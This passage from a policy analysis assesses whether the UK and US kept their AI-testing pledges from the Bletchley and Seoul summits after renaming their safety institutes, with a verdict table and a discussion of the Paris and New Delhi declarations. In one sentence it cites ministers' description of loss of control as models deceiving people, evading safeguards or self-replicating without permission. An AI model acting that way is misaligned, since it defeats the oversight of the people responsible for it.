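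The institute behaved as if the relationship was intact. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, AISI named the American center, under its new title, as one of the "technical authorities" it had worked with over the past three years. This was tactful and accurately described those years, but it does not show that the center had helped to restore access or that the dispute was over. The more practical sign came in November, when the institute had results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

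### Can the center oppose foreign rules and share tests?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center in 2025 to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. In principle, it can do that and still test models with the UK institute, because joint testing imposes no rules on companies and the UK institute has no power to make any. Common testing methods could also serve Lutnick's purpose, since companies would rather face one agreed set of tests than a different set in each country.

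Cooperation gets harder when the partner is also a regulator. The European Commission belongs to the International Network and enforces the EU's AI Act, the most likely target of Lutnick's instruction. When the center's staff help the Network improve its tests, they may also be helping the Commission enforce a law that their own government wants them to resist. They could hold back their best methods, but then the Network would produce weaker guidance for everyone, including the American agencies that use it.

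Britain is moving in the same direction by proposing a power to inspect AI companies and test their systems. McBride suggests that Washington could see a British-led network whose members need early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Some Americans already connect British regulation with access to American technology. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the lawyer Preston Byrne wrote that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech.

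So far, however, disagreement over regulation doesn't seem to have determined who gets access. The official who defended the September request talked about security and the companies' nationality, and didn't mention British law. The administration then relented as Narayan was preparing to argue, in a speech the day after the Telegraph's report, that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Washington would have been unlikely to restore access then if it had made access conditional on Britain giving up regulation.

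The center's independence looks like the more immediate problem. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office reportedly asked companies to withhold their models from the British, had reportedly been helping to manage the center since the spring. The center's scientists might well have wanted British colleagues to check their results, but they were in no position to object to the request. If Britain starts inspecting American companies, those scientists will have to decide whether to tell the UK institute about a flaw that a British regulator could use against an American firm. A written agreement on how each side may use shared findings would make that decision easier, and it would be better to negotiate one before such a case arises.

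## Did the changes break what the two governments pledged at the summits?

Britain has kept nearly all the pledges it made about AI testing at the 2023 and 2024 summits. The United States still tests models before release, but it has rejected the idea of safety it endorsed at those summits, and it publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether it shares its findings. The name changes themselves did not break any pledge, because no summit text required a government to call its testing body a safety institute.

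### The pledges and their verbs

Both governments endorsed five texts that bear on the institutes. The broadest, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union as participants. They "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks and to support an international network of safety research. Their agenda refers to public testing bodies only indirectly, as "relevant public sector capability".

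On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the main AI companies discussed testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The document is a chair's statement, Britain's record of what the participants had acknowledged and planned. That makes it slightly weaker than a declaration that governments adopt in their own names. In a press release at the time, the UK government called the plans to invest in testing and share results a "shared ambition".

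The other three texts come from the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them all. On 21 May leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. China did not join any of the three.

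| Undertaking | Operative words | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep public testing capacity | "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability" | Chair's statement |
| | "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes | Seoul Declaration |
| Test before release | Tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed" | Chair's statement |
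| Share findings | "will plan" to share outcomes, where this is safe, secure and appropriate | Chair's statement |
| | "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | Seoul ministerial statement |
| Build a common science of safety | "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Bletchley Declaration |
| | "shared ambition to develop an international network" | Seoul Statement of Intent |
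| Address the full range of named risks | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks | Bletchley Declaration |
| | "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks" | Seoul ministerial statement |

The pledges use weaker verbs where keeping them would cost more. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and to support research, which need not cost much, but they only "plan" to invest in testers, and only as their circumstances allow. When they say they "will plan" to share results, they commit only to making a plan. The sentence on testing before release uses "should", so a reader could take it as a description of good practice rather than a promise. By "support" in the Seoul Declaration, governments mostly express approval of institutes they were already building.

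The summit texts are more specific about the risks than about what governments would do. At Bletchley the countries singled out cyber-security, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control". The ministers in Seoul added chemical weapons and described what loss of control might involve, including models that deceive people, get round their safeguards or replicate themselves without permission. The chair's statement also called for tests to cover abilities that could cause significant societal harms.

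It also gave the two governments different roles. Governments recognised a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Most such models come from American companies, so this role fell mainly to the US government. Other governments were still responsible for protecting their citizens from severe risks, but had no comparable role in testing. Britain volunteered to do more, presenting its new institute as its contribution to the common effort and stating without qualification that it "will partner" with other countries to help them develop their own capability.

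### What kind of promise is this?

The summit pledges are all political commitments. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis 2020), a report for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, uses the term for agreements that are not legally binding. Governments promise each other something about their future behaviour, and only political or moral pressure holds them to it. Only parts of the summit texts meet this definition, because a government that "recognises" a risk or "affirms" a principle has not promised any particular action.

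The governments chose the verbs in their summit pledges deliberately. The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators who don't want to create legal obligations to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. It adds that a non-binding document may still carry "significant moral or political weight". British practice makes the same distinction. Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022) records a member of the House of Lords quoting government guidance that the difference between a treaty and a memorandum of understanding is whether the governments intended to create legally binding obligations, and that "there is no hybrid".

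The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no statement that they are non-binding, so a lawyer would have to infer the governments' intention from other evidence. The UN's International Law Commission is drafting conclusions on how to do this. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains that an express statement is normally enough. Without one, the lawyer weighs all the relevant elements together, including how the governments behaved afterwards, and no single element is decisive. The summit texts are easy to classify as non-binding because their verbs are soft, phrases such as "as appropriate" appear throughout, and there are no clauses on entry into force or settling disputes.

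The pledges created no legal obligations, so renaming an institute could not breach them in law. It would not have breached them even if they had been binding, because the leaders in Seoul supported "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". A center for standards or a security institute that tests frontier models easily counts as a relevant institution.

Non-binding texts can have some legal effects. For example, Fife notes that they may help to interpret a treaty. Santalova (2026) reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the commission has yet to study such effects in detail and that its special rapporteur plans to examine them in his next report. But nothing in the draft conclusions would make a government answerable for the name it gives a testing body.

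A government can still break a political commitment in three ways:

- Against its wording, by doing what the text rules out or stopping what it promised. Britain would have done this if it had closed its institute and put nothing in its place.
- Against its purpose, by continuing the activity for an end that the other governments did not share. A country might go on testing models, for instance, but only to help its own companies sell them.
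- In performance, by leaving the policy in place while the work withers. An institute with a fine mandate and no money for computers would be an example.

The pledges use soft verbs that make their wording hard to break, so most of the argument is about their purpose and how the governments have carried them out. Rishi Sunak's and Joe Biden's governments made all of these pledges, and Keir Starmer's and Donald Trump's governments inherited them. A treaty binds a state whoever is in power, but a political commitment depends much more on whether the next government feels bound by it, and other governments know this when they accept one. Still, such pledges would be worthless if every election cancelled them, and Britain and the United States both expect other countries to honour theirs.

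### The verdict on each pledge

The verdicts below cover everything each government has done up to December 2026, whether or not the renaming caused it.

| Undertaking | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Keep public testing capacity | Kept. The institute has over 100 technical staff and will get more money. | Weakened in performance. The center survives, but on the same $10 million as in 2024 and without a full-time head. |
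| Test before release | Kept. The institute still tests unreleased models, apart from an interruption in autumn 2026 that Washington reportedly caused. | Kept. The leading companies still give American agencies early access to new models. |
| Share findings | Kept. The institute publishes results on named models and works with allied institutes. | Not determinable. The last joint public report on an American model dates from 2024, but the center may share results privately. |
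| Build a common science of safety | Kept. Britain coordinates the International Network and has brought foreign partners into its funding of alignment research. | Broken in purpose and weakened in performance. The center still works on common test methods, but the White House treats a focus on safety as an obstacle to progress. |
| Address the full range of named risks | Weakened in performance. The institute ruled out work on bias but continued or expanded its work on the named frontier risks. | Weakened in wording and performance. The center's tasks omit loss of control, and the White House told NIST to delete misinformation from its risk guide. |

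Some of these verdicts are close, including the one on American testing capacity. The governments pledged only to invest "depending on their circumstances", and Congress set the American institute's budget of $10 million under Biden, so the verdict is not "broken". But the Seoul Declaration also supported efforts to create *or expand* institutes, and a flat budget pays for less testing per model as the number of models grows.

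In Seoul, ministers recognised a role in "promoting credible external evaluations". This did not require them to compel testing before release, which makes the American record easier to defend, since a government can promote evaluations through voluntary agreements. The Trump administration has more difficulty showing that the evaluations are credible, because the public has to take the center's unpublished work on American models on trust. Britain's evaluations are easy to judge, but others control its access to the models.

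The pledge in the chair's statement was to share findings with other countries where the model "will be deployed", not with the public. A center that sends its results confidentially to the British and Japanese governments would keep the pledge without publishing them. But popular chatbots are used almost everywhere, and publication is the only practical way to reach all the governments concerned. The pause in public reports that officials reportedly ordered in June 2026 therefore made the pledge much harder to keep, even if it didn't break it. The exception for cases where sharing would be unsafe also gives officials wide discretion to withhold findings, particularly about hacking or biological weapons.

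In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the British testers. This is a different matter, because the pledge concerned test results, not access to models. The pledge also hardly covers Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not deploy in Britain. The request is much better judged against the Bletchley resolution to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks. Delaying tests by the most experienced partner neither intensifies nor sustains that cooperation. If the administration had kept the restriction in place, "broken" would have been the right word for performance as well, but it relented in October, so "weakened" is fairer.

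The table's harshest verdict is on the purpose of the shared science. In the Statement of Intent, the United States affirmed that "safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the American delegation, said almost the reverse at the summit in New Delhi. He argued that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" rather than on concrete opportunities inhibits competition, entrenches leading companies and isolates developing countries (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

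He still supported some safeguards. He said that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it, and that regulation protecting the public interest helps earn that trust. His examples were protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting intellectual property, and safeguarding workers, families and communities. He also announced a standards initiative to give the public confidence in AI agents. Some of these aims overlap with the concerns of 2023, but none concerns the danger that brought governments to Bletchley Park, that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm.

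American scientists can do safety research for a government that dislikes the word "safety", as the center's guidance on AI agents that act without instructions shows. This suggests that the United States weakened its performance on its pledges but did not abandon the work. A government's purpose matters most when the science supports a policy it doesn't want. The leaders in Seoul intended common findings to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate, and a government that thinks safety slows innovation has much less reason to be guided by findings about danger.

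Britain arguably fell short of its pledges only on bias. The Bletchley Declaration affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing issues that include fairness and "bias mitigation". That passage concerns AI in daily life, such as housing, employment and justice, and comes before the declaration turns to frontier models. The pledge was also made by governments, not institutes, and the science department continued to work on bias through other programmes. Someone who reads the pledge narrowly could conclude that Britain kept it. The case that Britain fell short is stronger, because the chair's statement said tests of frontier models should cover significant societal harms, and no British body took over the tests for bias that the institute had once planned.

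The American problem under the same heading is larger, because disinformation is one of the three areas of frontier AI risk that the Bletchley Declaration singles out. The administration still asked the center to measure Chinese propaganda in Chinese models, but that is a narrow part of the subject. Deleting the topic of misinformation from NIST's general guidance is hard to reconcile with a resolution to identify and understand the risk.

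Ministers in Seoul also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the French summit of February 2025. The summit took place before either government renamed its institute, so the renamings cannot explain any failure to meet that date. The United States has since created a threshold for models with strong hacking abilities, but the NSA sets it in secret, whereas the ministers had wanted to work on thresholds with companies, academics and civil society.

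### Why did neither government sign in Paris?

Both governments refused to sign the statement that closed the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, three days before Kyle renamed the British institute. People often cite the refusal as proof that the governments had abandoned their earlier promises.

The statement was mainly about sharing the benefits of AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets, better jobs and environmental sustainability. It also announces a platform for public-interest AI and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They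 do not mention safety institutes or government testing. The signatories listed are 58 states, including China, India and France, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following the Americans, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government also pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cyber-security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it was worried about balancing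 environmental duties against the industry's need for energy and wanted to keep working closely with American partners.

The United States gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. If so, the two governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, since the British thought the text did too little on governance and security.

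The UK and US did not break their earlier pledges by declining to sign the Paris statement, whatever their reasons. Political commitments depend on consent, so the statement does not commit either government. Neither had promised at Bletchley or Seoul to endorse whatever the next summit produced. They had said that they looked forward to meeting again, and both sent delegations to Paris. It is also hard to find anything in the statement that would have helped the institutes, and signing it would not have changed any verdict in the table.

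The refusal is still evidence of motive, though stronger for one country than the other. The British explanation appears to fit the Bletchley pledges, because a government that cares about frontier risks might well find the Paris text too vague on security. Vance's speech at the same summit suggests that the American refusal does not fit them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact told the BBC that by refusing to sign, Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe AI. His concern is sensible, because political commitments depend mostly on reputation, but he was not accusing Britain of breaking its word.

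### What did both governments endorse in New Delhi?

A year later, both governments endorsed the declaration of the India AI Impact Summit. According to Fortune (2026), the declaration is non-binding, and 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it when it appeared. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including China and Russia.

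The declaration covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy. It does not use the word "safety" or mention the safety institutes, government testing or the earlier summits. It comes closest to discussing safety in a passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which recognises the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures and suitable policy frameworks. Most of its verbs are even weaker than those of 2023. The endorsers "take note of" voluntary platforms and guidelines, which commits them to almost nothing.

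The summits' language on AI risk softened between Bletchley and New Delhi. At Bletchley the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, when models were far more capable than in 2023, they noted that deepening their understanding of AI's "potential security aspects remains important". The wording is similar, but "risks" has been replaced by "security aspects" and "especially urgent" by "important".

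TIME reported that the "frontier AI commitments" companies made in New Delhi also did not openly mention the earlier summits' coordination efforts.

The new declaration does not cancel the old pledges. Its endorsers never say that it replaces them, and a government can easily do everything in both. But only political pressure holds governments to the old pledges. Each summit that doesn't mention testing makes it a little easier for a government to stop testing, because fewer of the others will complain.

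Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text also casts doubt on its explanation for not signing the Paris one. The New Delhi text leaves out global governance, which may have satisfied Britain's objection on that subject, but it also leaves out the "harder questions" of national security that Britain said the Paris text had neglected. Those questions may have mattered less to Britain in 2026, or they may never have been its main reason for refusing. A more charitable explanation is that Britain was by then pursuing them through its own institute and the International Network, and no longer expected much from summit declarations.

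The US endorsement was a small move back towards cooperation. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary arrangements even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. This is plausible. Kratsios told the summit in the same week that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and nothing in the declaration conflicted with that position. But the Bletchley and Seoul pledges were also voluntary, so opposition to binding rules cannot explain why the administration turned away from them.

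### Break or continuity?

The strongest argument that the changes broke the pledges is based on the purpose of the summits. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* called the launch of the two institutes one of the major tangible outcomes of Bletchley. The declarations could change nothing by themselves, and the two governments put their promise into practice through the institutes. Within 19 months, both governments had removed "safety" from the institutes' names, and Lutnick had told the American institute to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance. On this view, it is pedantic to ask whether "relevant institutions" covers the new bodies, because other governments agreed to build a common science of safety with the United States, which now considers safety the wrong subject.

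Kratsios gave the best evidence for this case, although he meant it as a boast. In New Delhi he said that Vance had sought in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He welcomed the summits' shift from safety to action to impact, but complained that the changes might be mostly cosmetic because too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He would have had no reason to complain about cosmetic changes elsewhere if the US government had only changed its own wording.

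Critics have been less direct about Britain than about the United States. Dudfield feared for the country's credibility, and Birtwistle objected when the institute gave up work on bias. Neither claimed that Britain had dropped its other pledges, and the table would not support that claim, since four of the five British verdicts are "kept". The institute's research on loss of control, the risk that sounds least like ordinary "security", grew substantially after the renaming.

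The case that the United States broke its pledges is much stronger, but only with regard to the center's purpose. The center still exists, still has early access to models and still belongs to the International Network. If the administration had wanted to repudiate Bletchley completely, it could have closed the center and left the Network in 2025, and few Republicans would have objected.

Some argue that the institutes' work continued despite the changes. Brookings, under the heading "AI safety abides", points out that the American center survived its renaming and that federal guidance still directs agencies to favour AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a similar point in June 2025, when he welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission". In Britain, Ian Hogarth went further and said the institute had focused on security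 from the start.

The summit texts do much to support the argument that the 2025 changes broke no pledge. The Bletchley countries called for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and the leaders in Seoul presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The texts left each government free to decide how much to spend and which kind of institution to build.

This argument works for Britain, except in Hogarth's version, which leaves out the societal harms that the institute was also set up to study. It is weaker for the United States, for two reasons. First, some of its evidence is out of date. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American center "still convenes" the international network, but Britain had taken over as coordinator three months earlier, and in September the White House reportedly tried to put British testers at the back of the queue. Second, if "as appropriate"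 and "depending on their circumstances" allow anything short of closing the center, the United States could hardly have broken its pledges and deserves little credit for keeping them.

The administration could therefore settle part of the dispute over the American record by saying which governments receive the center's findings on new American models, and how soon. If Britain, Japan and the other Network members get the findings before the models are released, the center is still doing much of what Biden's government promised in 2023, whatever Kratsios says about safety. Otherwise, the pledge to share findings has lapsed as well.
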